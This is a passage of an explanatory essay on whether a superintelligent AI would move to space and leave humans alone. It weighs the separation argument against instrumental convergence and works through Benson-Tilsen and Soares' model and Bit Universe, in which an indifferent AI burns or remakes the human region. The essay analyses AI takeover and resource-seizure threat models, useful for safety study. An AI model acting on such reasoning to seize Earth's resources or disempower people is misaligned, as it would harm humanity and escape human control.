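# Whether a superintelligent AI would live apart from humans and leave them alone

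## The argument that AI would leave humans alone

The separation argument holds that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would leave humans alone. On this view, it would live where humans cannot, such as deep space or the asteroid belt, and Earth would offer it too little to fight over. The physicist Frank Tipler, the software entrepreneur Zeljko Svedic and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have each defended some version of the argument. Critics answer that an AI that did not care about humans would not care about sparing their planet either. They argue that it would use Earth's matter and sunlight along with everything else, or would remove humans because they might one day threaten it.

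Many accounts of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe begin with developers failing to give a system the goals they intended. If the separation argument is sound, that failure need not lead to catastrophe, because the AI could pursue its unintended goals away from humans.

### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for machines that outperform the best human brains in practically every field (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*). One much-discussed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI programs a more capable copy of itself, that copy programs a better one, and so on. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, whose startup is trying to build such a system, puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about ten percent within two years and fifty percent within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will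 Soon Go "Foom"?*, *Der Spiegel*).

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Those goals might be hostile to humans, fixated on some arbitrary quantity, or almost right. The term "indifferent AI" is narrower and means an AI whose goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. Almost any developer would intend an AI to care at least somewhat about people, so an indifferent AI would nearly always be misaligned too.

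Benson-Tilsen and Soares define indifference formally. They divide the universe into regions and describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same number. An AI that was indifferent to Earth in this sense would score a living planet and a bare rock equally, so it would neither wish humans harm nor value their survival.

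In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power from humans without their consent. A misaligned AI would not necessarily take over. It might be too weak or, if Tipler and the others are right, might have no use for the power.

### Who has made the argument

The idea that machines belong in space is much older than the argument that AI would leave humans alone. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces discussion of such machines back at least 150 years. It includes stories, such as Philip K. Dick's *Autofac*, in which robots travel to other worlds in place of humans. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that people in space need massive machinery that imitates Earth, while small probes already cruise the solar system without needing protection from vacuum, radiation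 or extreme temperatures. "Outer space is prime grazing land for machinery," Moravec wrote, and predicted robot mines and robot-building factories on the Moon or in the asteroids.

Moravec expected this to lead to competition in which humans might keep up "only by profoundly changing ourselves". The writer Charles Platt, in a passage that Elon University reproduces, described the move to space as a hazard. Robots programmed to serve people with maximum efficiency would look for cheap energy, cheap raw materials and as little regulation as possible, all of which they would find in the asteroid belt. Platt's robots would still work for customers on Earth, however, and their factories would drop finished goods back to the planet.

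*AI's Will Save Us All* (Tipler 2015) argues that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". Tipler was answering the website Edge's annual question, "What do you think about machines that think?", as nearly 200 public intellectuals did in January 2015 (Bensinger 2015, *What to think about machines that think*). Tipler reasons that the Sun will one day engulf Earth and that no carbon-based animal is fit to live anywhere else, so AIs and "human downloads" (human minds running on computers) will be the ones to colonise space. Tipler gives two reasons not to fear them. The first is that violence declines as technological civilisation advances, a claim Tipler takes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, and that AIs will begin life as individuals with a scientist's peaceable attitude, having no tribe to fight for. The second is that humans need "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small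 planet", while AIs will have the rest of the universe.

Only the second ground, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone, belongs to the separation argument. It is one of the claims that Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to examine. The peace Tipler describes also has a time limit, because when the end of Earth comes near, any human who does not want to die will have to become a download.

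Svedic, the founder of a company that tests programming skills, published the essay "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias" on a personal blog in the same year. Svedic does not claim to be an AI researcher, and the essay's argument draws more on biology than on computing. Svedic proposes that most conflicts between species arise from competition over resources or from irrational behaviour, meaning behaviour that harms a species' own long-term survival, as human pollution does. A superintelligence would need different resources from ours and would be far more rational, so both causes would be weak. Polar cold would help cool its hardware, vacuum would help it make electronics, and the constant strong sunlight of space would power its solar panels. A voyage of a few hundred years to a nearby star would not much burden something that does not age. Svedic supports this with tables comparing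 human and machine habitats, and argues that the real danger of conflict comes from human attempts to control the AI.

Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed the long short-term memory network later used for speech recognition and translation on billions of phones, has discussed the subject for more than a decade, with shifting emphasis. His earliest statement, from around 2011, is not reassuring. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He expects many users to give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and the laws of physics and the supply of resources to determine which AIs multiply and dominate.

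By 2016 the argument centred on space. Schmidhuber told a WIRED conference that year, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, that trillions of self-replicating robot factories would occupy the asteroid belt by 2050, that AI would colonize the galaxy a few million years later, and that humans would play no big role. In a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he reduced the time needed to cover the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years and said AIs would go because most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere". Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay he wrote for a conference in November 2017, gives the figure usually cited for this claim, that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The essay also predicts a great variety of AIs that compete and collaborate, with partly conflicting goals, rather than one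 AI that rules everything. It predicts that most of them will find the opportunities in space more interesting than life on Earth.

Schmidhuber's second argument, after the one about resources, is about attention. In BCG's 2017 interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because those are the ones they can compete or collaborate with. Politicians pay attention to other politicians, and frogs to other frogs. He argues that superintelligent AIs would likewise focus on each other and pay humans about as much attention as humans pay to ants. People do not set out to exterminate ants merely because people are smarter, and he adds that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

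Curiosity would give AIs a reason not to leave humans alone, at least for a while. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber predicts that future AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, then lose interest once they understand it. The description of a later interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (Scarfe, 2025), adds that AI scientists would have a motive to protect life, though they would be more interested in other AIs and in cosmic expansion. In July 2026 Schmidhuber told Schlak that robots able to operate the machines and tools that only humans can handle today could build more of their own kind, and so begin a "civilization of machines". That remark concerns how machines might manage without human labour and doesn't address where they would settle.

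### The argument step by step

None of these authors sets the reasoning out as a chain of premises. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Machines' needs differ from ours and are best met where humans cannot live.
2. Those places hold far more resources than Earth.
3. An AI with those resources would gain too little from Earth to bother taking it.
4. Fighting humans would cost the AI more than it gained.
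5. So the AI would leave us alone.

The claims about needs and resources explain why the AI would go, but not why it would leave Earth untouched, since an AI could move its main operations to the asteroid belt and still come back for the planet. Premises 3 and 4 have to supply that reason. Tipler's essay skips this step, concluding from the size of the universe that AI would be peaceful without comparing what an AI would gain from Earth with what it would give up to take it.

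Let *g* be how much taking Earth would advance the AI's goals, and let *c* be how much it would set them back through diverted machinery and energy, delay, and the damage humans might do in resisting. An indifferent AI leaves Earth alone if *g* is smaller than *c*. Premise 3 is a reason to think *g* is small, and premise 4 is that *c* is larger than *g*.

Much of the argument's appeal is that none of its five steps requires the AI to be kind. It is supposed to work for a misaligned AI, even one that is indifferent to humans. But if Schmidhuber is right that there will be many AIs with many goals, the conclusion has to hold for every AI that could take Earth and that the others would not stop, even if most of them prefer the asteroids.

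### Four outcomes that go by the same name

People who say that a superintelligence would "leave us alone" or "let us live" may mean quite different futures. In the future that the five steps describe, the AI departs and ignores Earth. Humans keep the planet and go on governing themselves, much as they would have if the AI had never existed.

An AI might instead protect Earth as a kind of nature reserve. To do that, it would have to value life, or at least find it worth studying, as the AI scientists in Scarfe's summary do. Humans might live well in the reserve, but the AI would decide what could happen there. If it never gave that power back, humans would survive but permanently lose control over their future, an outcome called disempowerment.

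The argument from trade, by contrast, assumes continued contact. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage, and Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are useful to almost any intelligent system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite both alongside Tipler as reasons people have given for expecting no conflict, but Hall's AI stays on good terms with humans because it gains from trading with them, whereas Tipler's has no further dealings with them.

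Lastly, an AI might keep a few humans under its control as specimens or something like pets, a possibility that Elon Musk raised in 2015. The AI would have spared humanity in the narrowest sense, since the species would survive, but it would still have taken over, and nearly everyone might be dead.

Evidence for one of these futures can count against another. If Schmidhuber is right that AIs would be deeply curious about life, an AI would be less likely to leave and take no further interest in humans. A reserve would be more likely, and perhaps captivity too, since a scientist who is curious about a species may well keep some of its members in a laboratory.

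### Having no need to harm, and having a reason not to

The claim that an AI has no need to harm humans is different from the claim that it has a reason not to, and either can be true without the other. The first means that the AI can get what it wants without hurting anyone. The second means that the AI counts harm to humans against an action, even when the action would otherwise be useful.

A landowner has no plans for her meadow, so this year she leaves it alone. If someone then offers her a modest sum for the gravel underneath, her only reason to refuse is the trouble of digging. A neighbour who loves his meadow may refuse the same sum, or may accept a much larger one, but either way he gives the meadow itself some weight in his decision.

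In the notation above, let *w* be the weight that an AI's goals give to leaving humans unharmed. The AI leaves Earth alone if *g* is smaller than *c* + *w*. For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero by definition, so its choice depends only on *g* and *c*, and either could change as its technology improved. Schmidhuber's comparison with ants relies on a lack of need, since people have no reason to wipe ants out. Tipler (2012) instead appealed to ethics, arguing in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* that an ethics built into science and rationality would stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". Such an ethics would protect humans even if the AIs badly wanted Earth, provided that it exists and binds them.

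### Instrumental convergence

The main theoretical challenge to the separation argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources, and he called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom refined this idea into the present thesis in 2012. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more energy and matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count space travel among these widely useful means because it gives an agent access to more of the universe. People who accept instrumental convergence therefore expect a superintelligence to go into space, as Tipler and Schmidhuber do, but they do not see this as a reason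 for it to leave Earth's resources unused.

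## Whether machines and humans need the same places

Svedic makes the most detailed case for the first two premises of the separation argument, on machines' needs and the resources of space, by comparing humans with computers on materials, energy, temperature, pressure, land and lifespan. Several of the differences are smaller than they look. The comparison also best fits an AI that has already left Earth, but a real one would start here, where all the chip factories are.

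### Svedic's comparison, item by item

People depend on farms, houses, power lines and vehicles, which use the same steel, copper and aluminium as a data centre. Chip factories also use large amounts of very pure water. Comparing only the human body with a computer misses this overlap, because about 96 percent of the body by weight is oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, while a computer is largely metals, silicon and plastic.

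Humans run on food and computers run on electricity, but sunlight can produce both. A crop stores about one percent of the light that falls on it, while a good solar panel converts over twenty percent. Wheat fields and solar farms suit the same flat, sunny ground, so on Earth this difference does not keep humans and computers apart. They also already share power grids. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, cites US assessments that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 by 2028.

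Chips tolerate vacuum and a much wider range of temperatures than people do. Svedic is also right that polar cold would help cool an AI's hardware, because cold air and seawater carry heat away by contact. A vacuum contains nothing to carry heat, which is why a thermos flask keeps coffee hot. A computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The polar regions are therefore much better for cooling than empty space.

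The claim that vacuum would help with making electronics has some merit, since several steps of chipmaking already use vacuum chambers. A test bed for semiconductor manufacturing flew on a Falcon 9 rocket in July 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). But chipmakers on Earth can pump out a chamber wherever they like, and being in orbit doesn't simplify the lithography machines or the supply of pure chemicals.

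Machines differ from humans most in how much land they need. The ecological footprint of a person in an industrialised country, meaning the land needed to sustain them, is typically 3 to 10 hectares, according to the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025). Anyone who wants to live in space permanently has to reproduce what that land does, whereas a computer needs only a power supply and a way to shed heat.

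Although Svedic's AI does not age, its hardware would wear out. According to van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), satellites in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, are designed to last about five years. Turyshev allows for solar arrays losing 5 to 25 percent of their output over a mission. An AI could outlast any particular machine by copying itself to a new one, as long as replacements were still being made. On a voyage of several hundred years, it would have to carry a factory to make them.

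### Power and cooling for a one-gigawatt station

Suppose that an AI builds a computing station that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and puts it in orbit around the Sun at Earth's distance. Sunlight there delivers 1,361 watts to every square metre that faces the Sun. Panels with an efficiency of 30 percent, which van Berkel assumes, turn this into 408 watts of electricity. The station therefore needs

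1,000,000,000 W ÷ 408 W/m² ≈ 2.45 million m²

of panels, a square about 1.6 kilometres on a side.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. A perfectly black surface radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre (the Stefan-Boltzmann law), where *T* is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K, or 27 °C, it radiates 459 watts per square metre from each side. A flat radiator edge-on to the Sun can use both sides, so each square metre radiates 918 watts and the station needs about 1.09 million square metres of radiator, a square just over a kilometre on a side.

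A hotter radiator can be much smaller. At 350 K the station would need a little over half the area it needs at 300 K, although its chips would have to run hotter than the radiator for heat to flow outward. A colder radiator must be larger, since at 150 K it sheds only a sixteenth as much heat per square metre as at 300 K. An AI could recover some of this loss, because the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information falls in proportion to temperature. Even at that limit, which today's chips are nowhere near, halving the temperature would halve the energy per operation but require eight times the radiator area for the same computing.

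Real hardware needs more panel and radiator area. Turyshev's worked example needs 5,640 square metres of panels and 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt, or 5.6 and 2.5 square kilometres for the gigawatt station. It allows for ageing panels, losses in the electronics, and the heat that a radiator near Earth absorbs from its surroundings. A small design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) sheds about two kilowatts of heat through a panel measuring two metres by three. At that rate, a gigawatt station would need about three square kilometres of radiator.

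The separate radiator may be unnecessary. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes sandwiching the chips between the solar cells and a radiating back plate. Such a panel should stay cool enough for the chips. A black plate that faces the Sun at Earth's distance and radiates from both sides settles at about 331 K (58 °C), whether or not some of the sunlight powers computation before becoming heat.

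So neither power nor cooling rules out living in space, but only power is easier to get there. The 2.45 square kilometres of panels in the simple case cover as much area as the ecological footprint of 25 to 80 people in rich countries. On the ground, 24 tonnes of water a second, the flow of a modest river, would carry off the same gigawatt while warming by ten degrees.

### Earth, the Moon, Mercury and the asteroid belt

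The places that people propose for machines differ from one another about as much as they differ from Earth.

| Place | Sunlight, W/m² | Energy to escape its gravity, MJ/kg | Mass (Earth = 1) | What wears machines out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface | about 185, averaged over night, season and cloud | 63 | 1 | oxygen, water, weather |
| Moon | 1,361 by day | 2.8 | 0.012 | abrasive dust, radiation, two-week nights |
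| Mercury | about 9,100 by day | 9 | 0.055 | heat above 400 °C by day, long freezing nights, radiation |
| Asteroid belt | about 190 | 0.13 from Ceres, the largest body | 0.0004 | radiation, small impacts |

The asteroid belt, where both Platt and Schmidhuber put their robot factories, gets little sunlight. A panel there that always faces the Sun receives about as much light as an average patch of ground on Earth, and the gigawatt station would need about 18 square kilometres of panels. The belt also contains little matter, with all the asteroids together having about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass.

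Materials in the asteroid belt are easier to extract than those on a planet. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes nearly 500 times as much energy as lifting it off Ceres, before counting the inefficiency of rockets. Many asteroids are fragments, and some of these are rich in iron and nickel that would have sunk to the core on a planet. Other asteroids contain carbon and water, which the Moon mostly lacks. Mercury has the best sunlight and a lot of iron, but most of the iron is deep inside.

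Earth is hard on machinery, because oxygen and water corrode metal, and rain, mud and ice get into moving parts. But its metals are easier to mine, because hot water and volcanic activity concentrated them into ores over billions of years, a process that never took place on the Moon. Engineers also have long experience with rust, and painting a machine to prevent it costs less than launching the machine into space.

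Premise 2 holds overwhelmingly for energy. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so Schmidhuber's figure of "less than a billionth" is correct. The premise is much weaker for solid matter, because Earth contains about half of the rock and metal between the Sun and Jupiter. The giant planets contain more, but it lies under thousands of kilometres of gas. Earth would be almost negligible to an AI that needed a lot of energy and little matter, but it would be the biggest single stock of material within easy reach for an AI that wanted to build on the largest possible scale.

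### What ecology says about living apart

In ecology, a species' niche is the set of conditions and resources it needs. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew pairs of single-celled *Paramecium* species together in tubes. When two species competed for the same food, one drove the other to extinction. Another pair both survived, because one species fed on bacteria suspended in the liquid and the other mostly on yeast at the bottom. Svedic in effect argues that humans and machines are like this second pair.

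The standard model of competition, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, says how small the overlap must be. Let *H* be the number of people Earth could support if there were no machines, and *M* the number of machines that the machines' own resources could support. Let *a* be how much an average machine takes of what people need, counted in persons, so that *a* is one half if two machines crowd out one person. People can hold their own against a full population of machines only if

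*a* × *M* < *H*.

If the solar system can support a billion times as many machines as Earth can support people, then *a* has to stay below one billionth. It might stay that low if practically every machine lived in space, but if one machine in a billion settled on Earth and took up as much as a person does, that would be enough to crowd people out. Premise 2 therefore counts against the conclusion as well as for it, because the more machines the rest of the solar system can support, the smaller the fraction of them that could crowd people out by coming back.

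The analogy also fails because an AI could change its niche much faster than most organisms can. *Paramecium* cannot decide to eat something else, and an animal's niche usually shifts over many generations. Humans are the exception, having used clothing and fire to spread from the tropics to the Arctic. An AI that designed its own hardware would be even more of an exception, because it could build robots that work in mud as readily as robots that work in vacuum.

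Orangutans are a less reassuring comparison than Gause's tubes. They live in trees and eat mostly fruit, and people have little use for their diet or their way of life. Their different needs have not protected them, because people want the same land for growing oil palms and are clearing the forests to get it.

### An AI would start on Earth

Even if machines would eventually be better off in space, the first superintelligence would start in data centres on the ground. It would depend on power stations, chip factories, mines and launch sites that people built for themselves, and on people to run many of them. Its needs would therefore overlap most with ours at the beginning.

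Companies have begun to test how much computing can move into space. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a prototype satellite built with the Earth-imaging company Planet (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's AI chips and has about a kilowatt of solar power, in an orbit that keeps its panels in almost constant sunlight. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, the chips will run a small language model for only 15 minutes at a time because it is hard to get rid of the heat, and the radiators are among the heaviest parts on board. Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test". US data centres drew an average of 20 gigawatts in 2023, about twenty million times the satellite's solar power.

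Radiation looks like less of an obstacle than heat. Google tested its chips in a proton beam before the launch, and they kept working after nearly three times the dose they would receive on a five-year mission, according to TechRepublic's *Google Aims to Power AI Data Centers from Space*. Google concluded in late 2025 that neither fundamental physics nor "insurmountable economic barriers" stood in the way of computing in space, though heat, communication with the ground and reliability were still unsolved problems, as quoted in Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

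SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has much larger plans. It applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites and described them as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power, according to a notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026). The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November. Hu (2026), in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*, reports that SpaceX must deploy a tenth of the satellites by November 2035 and half by November 2038. Each satellite would supply about 120 kilowatts of computing, roughly as much as one modern rack of AI chips, and SpaceX plans to launch the first at the end of 2027. The rival company Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

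The launch cost depends on how much a satellite weighs per kilowatt of computing and how much it costs to launch a kilogram. Van Berkel uses Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne and an expected price of $200 per kilogram on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. At those rates, a gigawatt of computing would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch, which is modest compared with the $35–60 billion cost of building a gigawatt data centre on the ground.

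Turyshev's satellites are three to six times heavier, at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, so a gigawatt of them would weigh 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Launching them would cost $7–12 billion at $200 per kilogram. At about $3,400 per kilogram, the current Falcon 9 price that Turyshev's comparison implies, it would cost $115–200 billion, excluding the satellites themselves. Free sunlight would save only about $0.6 billion a year, which is van Berkel's estimate of the energy bill for a gigawatt data centre on the ground.

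Much therefore depends on Starship. It first reached orbit in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *SpaceX puts Starship megarocket in orbit for first time* (2026), and Hu reports that in November SpaceX recovered the upper stage for the first time but not the booster. SpaceX warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in investor filings, so this warning is weaker evidence than the engineering studies.

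Training an AI in orbit is harder than running a finished one there. Training spreads a single calculation over many thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Even on the ground, this exchange took 20 to 50 percent of the time in one set of estimates van Berkel cites for an older model. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a data centre with 8,000 satellites that each link by laser to their nearest neighbours. In the data centre, at least 4,000 links connect one half of the racks to the other, so one half can all send to the other at once. By van Berkel's formulas, about 89 links would connect the two halves of a flat grid of satellites, and about 400 would connect the two halves of a cube. Van Berkel concludes that running models in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete. If so, an AI that wanted to build its own successor would have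 a reason to stay on the ground.

These studies assess orbital computing as a business with customers on Earth, but an AI working for itself would not be such a business. Turyshev finds that computing in space makes most sense when the data are already there, and much of the difficulty comes from moving data to and from the ground. An AI in deep space could do without that link and might accept costs that no investor would, but for now it would still need supplies from Earth.

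Every satellite in these plans comes from factories on Earth. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Starmind's computers are to use a platform from the chip designer NVIDIA. If each satellite lasted five years, a gigawatt of orbital computing in 100-kilowatt satellites would need about 2,000 replacements a year, or more than five a day. If the launches stopped, most of the satellites would stop working within a decade.

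To live apart from Earth, an AI would need machines in space that could make more machines, including chips. No one has built such machines. An article on Centauri Dreams says self-copying probes are far beyond present abilities, noting that no machine in space can grow, as even the simplest bacterium does. A reader commented that machines could make most of their own parts from local material and import only the high-technology components. That would greatly reduce the weight of the imports, but they would still include chips, the parts an AI needs most.

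A superintelligence might solve this problem much faster than people could, and then its time on Earth might be short. Suppose it sent a thousand-tonne seed factory to the asteroids that could double its mass every year. After 20 years, the AI would have about a billion tonnes of industry and would have taken very little from Earth. But Earth's steelworks already produce nearly two billion tonnes a year, and the seed would need about 21 doublings to match that output. An AI in no hurry could wait, but one that wanted to expand quickly would do better to take over existing industry, build more of it on Earth, and launch from that larger base. Its heaviest demands on Earth's land, power and metals would then come before it left.

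## Why an indifferent AI might take Earth's resources as well

Premise 3 of the separation argument is that an AI with the resources of space would gain too little from Earth to bother taking it. An indifferent AI has no other reason to hold back, so for such an AI the premise holds only if it would gain less from Earth's resources than it would lose by taking them.

### An AI can take both

A superintelligent AI would not have to choose between Earth's resources and those in space, just as a company that owns one enormous mine will still open a small one if the small one makes a profit. People who expect an AI to leave humans alone usually argue that Earth is hardly worth having because space offers billions of times as much sunlight, but this only shows that space is the larger source.

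In reply to Tipler, Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that space may be a better place than Earth for computers and solar panels. But they argue that anyone who claims an AI would leave Earth alone must show that stripping the biosphere, in addition to everything else, would use more resources than it yielded.

Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light still comes to about 174,000 terawatts, nearly nine thousand times the power humanity uses. An AI spread across the solar system would need only a tiny part of its resources to collect that light. The gain *g* from taking Earth looks negligible relative to the whole solar system, but so does the cost *c*.

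The comparison with space does matter while machinery is scarce. If an AI has a single self-copying factory that would grow faster on Mercury, sending it to Earth means giving up the extra growth, and *c* has to include that loss. But machines that copy themselves do not stay scarce, and once the AI can send a factory to each place, Mercury's advantages are no reason to leave Earth alone.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

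Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this reply into a mathematical model. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2015 announcement, highly capable AIs in the model nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources they gain are worth more than those they use to extract them.

The model has *n* regions, one of which can stand for Earth, and the AI's utility is the sum of the scores it gives them:

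*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the state of region *i* when the AI finishes. For an AI that is indifferent to Earth, Earth's term is a constant.

The AI also has a stock of resources, which can include energy, matter and technology. At each time step it divides the stock among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its action changes the region's state and returns resources, which may be more or less than it put in. The model can include travel by requiring the AI to spend resources to reach a distant region before it can do anything there. The AI can always do nothing, which uses no resources. It follows whichever feasible plan ends with the highest *U*. An action in one region has no direct effect on any other, so Earth can matter to an indifferent AI only through the resources it supplies.

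Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it yields no new resources. They call a plan for one region a cheap lunch if it returns all the resources the AI puts in and at some point yields extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources from the AI. A cheap lunch is compatible with the AI's plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan for those regions leaves idle.

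The paper's example of a "cheap lunch" is making solar panels, which uses energy at the start and recovers it later. Strictly, this doesn't meet the paper's definition, which requires every time step to return what went into it. The example fits only if a time step is long enough to cover both making the panels and recovering the energy.

### The three theorems

Suppose Earth offers a compatible cheap lunch. Let *u* be the best score the AI can reach in the other regions without using anything from Earth, and let *v* be a score it can reach there if it also uses the resources the lunch yields.

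By Theorem 1, if an AI is indifferent to Earth, at least one of its best plans takes resources from Earth. The proof starts with a best plan that takes nothing and adds the "lunch", a set of actions that takes resources from Earth and returns whatever it borrows from the rest of the plan. The rest of the plan can therefore go ahead as before. Because the AI is indifferent to Earth, changes there don't affect the plan's score, so the new plan is exactly as good as the old one.

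By Theorem 2, if the AI is indifferent to Earth and *v* > *u*, every one of its best plans takes resources from Earth. Because the AI is indifferent, Earth adds the same fixed amount to the score of every plan. Apart from that amount, a plan that takes nothing from Earth scores at most *u*, while at least one plan that takes resources scores *v*, which is higher.

Theorem 3 covers an AI that does care what happens on Earth. Let Δ be the difference between the scores it gives to the best and worst possible states of Earth. If *v* > *u* + Δ, every best plan still takes resources from Earth, because the AI gains more elsewhere than it could lose from anything that happens to Earth.

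In the notation of the separation argument, *v* − *u* is the gain *g*, and Δ is the largest possible value of *w*, the weight the AI gives to leaving humans unharmed. The cost *c* drops out because a cheap lunch by definition uses up nothing that the AI needs elsewhere. The theorems therefore assume that the AI benefits on balance from taking Earth's resources. Defenders of separation dispute this assumption, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue for it separately.

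The theorems also don't specify how much the AI takes. An AI that installed a single solar panel in the Sahara, or bought copper at the market price, would satisfy all three.

### A Bit Universe with eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe to show how an AI might go on to take everything. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

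In a simple example, the human region holds the bits 1111 and the AI's region holds 0000. The AI gets one point for each 1 in its own region and starts with no energy. If it spares the human region, it can get energy only by burning its own bits. It can burn two of them to flip the other two to 1, which leaves XX11 (X marks a burned bit) and a score of 2. If it burns the four human bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and score 4.

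Now let each 1 in the human region be worth *w* points to the AI. The table shows the AI's highest possible total for each number of human bits it burns.

| Human bits burned | Points from the AI's own region | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4*w* |
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 3*w* |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2*w* |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + *w* |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The AI does best to spare all four human bits if *w* is above 1/2 and to burn all four if *w* is below 1/2. It never does better by burning only some of them. The threshold is 1/2 because burning two human bits saves the AI from burning one of its own, which it can then flip to a 1 for an extra point.

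If there is also a third region, with plenty of bits that neither the AI nor the humans care about, the AI can burn four of those bits to flip its whole region to 1s without touching the human region, for a total of 4 + 4*w*. Burning the human bits as well would reduce the total to 4, so any *w* above zero is now enough to protect humans. At *w* = 0, both plans score 4 and the AI has no preference between them.

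Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, in their model universe, an AI indifferent to the human region burns all of the bits there, or all but one, as long as the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits. But they assume that the AI cares about every other region, so the model has no spare fuel outside the human region. The proof no longer works if there is a third region full of spare fuel.

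A tie gives humans little protection, because any small advantage to using their resources would break it. Suppose the AI has two regions of 0000 to fill and can burn one bit and flip one bit per region at each step. It finishes in nine steps if it uses fuel from the third region alone, and in five if it burns the human bits too. The final score is the same, but an AI that cared even slightly about speed would burn the human bits.

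The third region also has to be large compared with what the AI wants. If the AI had a hundred 0s to fill and only ten spare bits to burn, it would be short of energy again, and the threshold for sparing humans would go back to 1/2. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and extinction risk, relies on this kind of shortage. In its simplest failure scenario, an AI that does not care about humans takes over and uses ever more energy to pursue its goal. The supply is finite, so in the limit the AI takes the energy humans need. This reasoning is sound for an AI that reaches that limit, but an AI that could fully meet its goals with less energy might never reach it.

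A positive *w* doesn't help humans either, unless the AI's preferences for their region match their own. Suppose people have arranged their bits as 1001 and like them that way. An AI with energy to spare and any *w* above zero will change them to 1111, and raising *w* only strengthens its incentive to do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that in the Bit Universe, the AI either uses the human region as fuel or remakes it to fit its own preferences.

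### Whether Earth would pay

Outside the toy world, Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an AI could clearly gain more resources from Earth than it would spend taking them. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter hold another 10⁸ joules per square metre on average.

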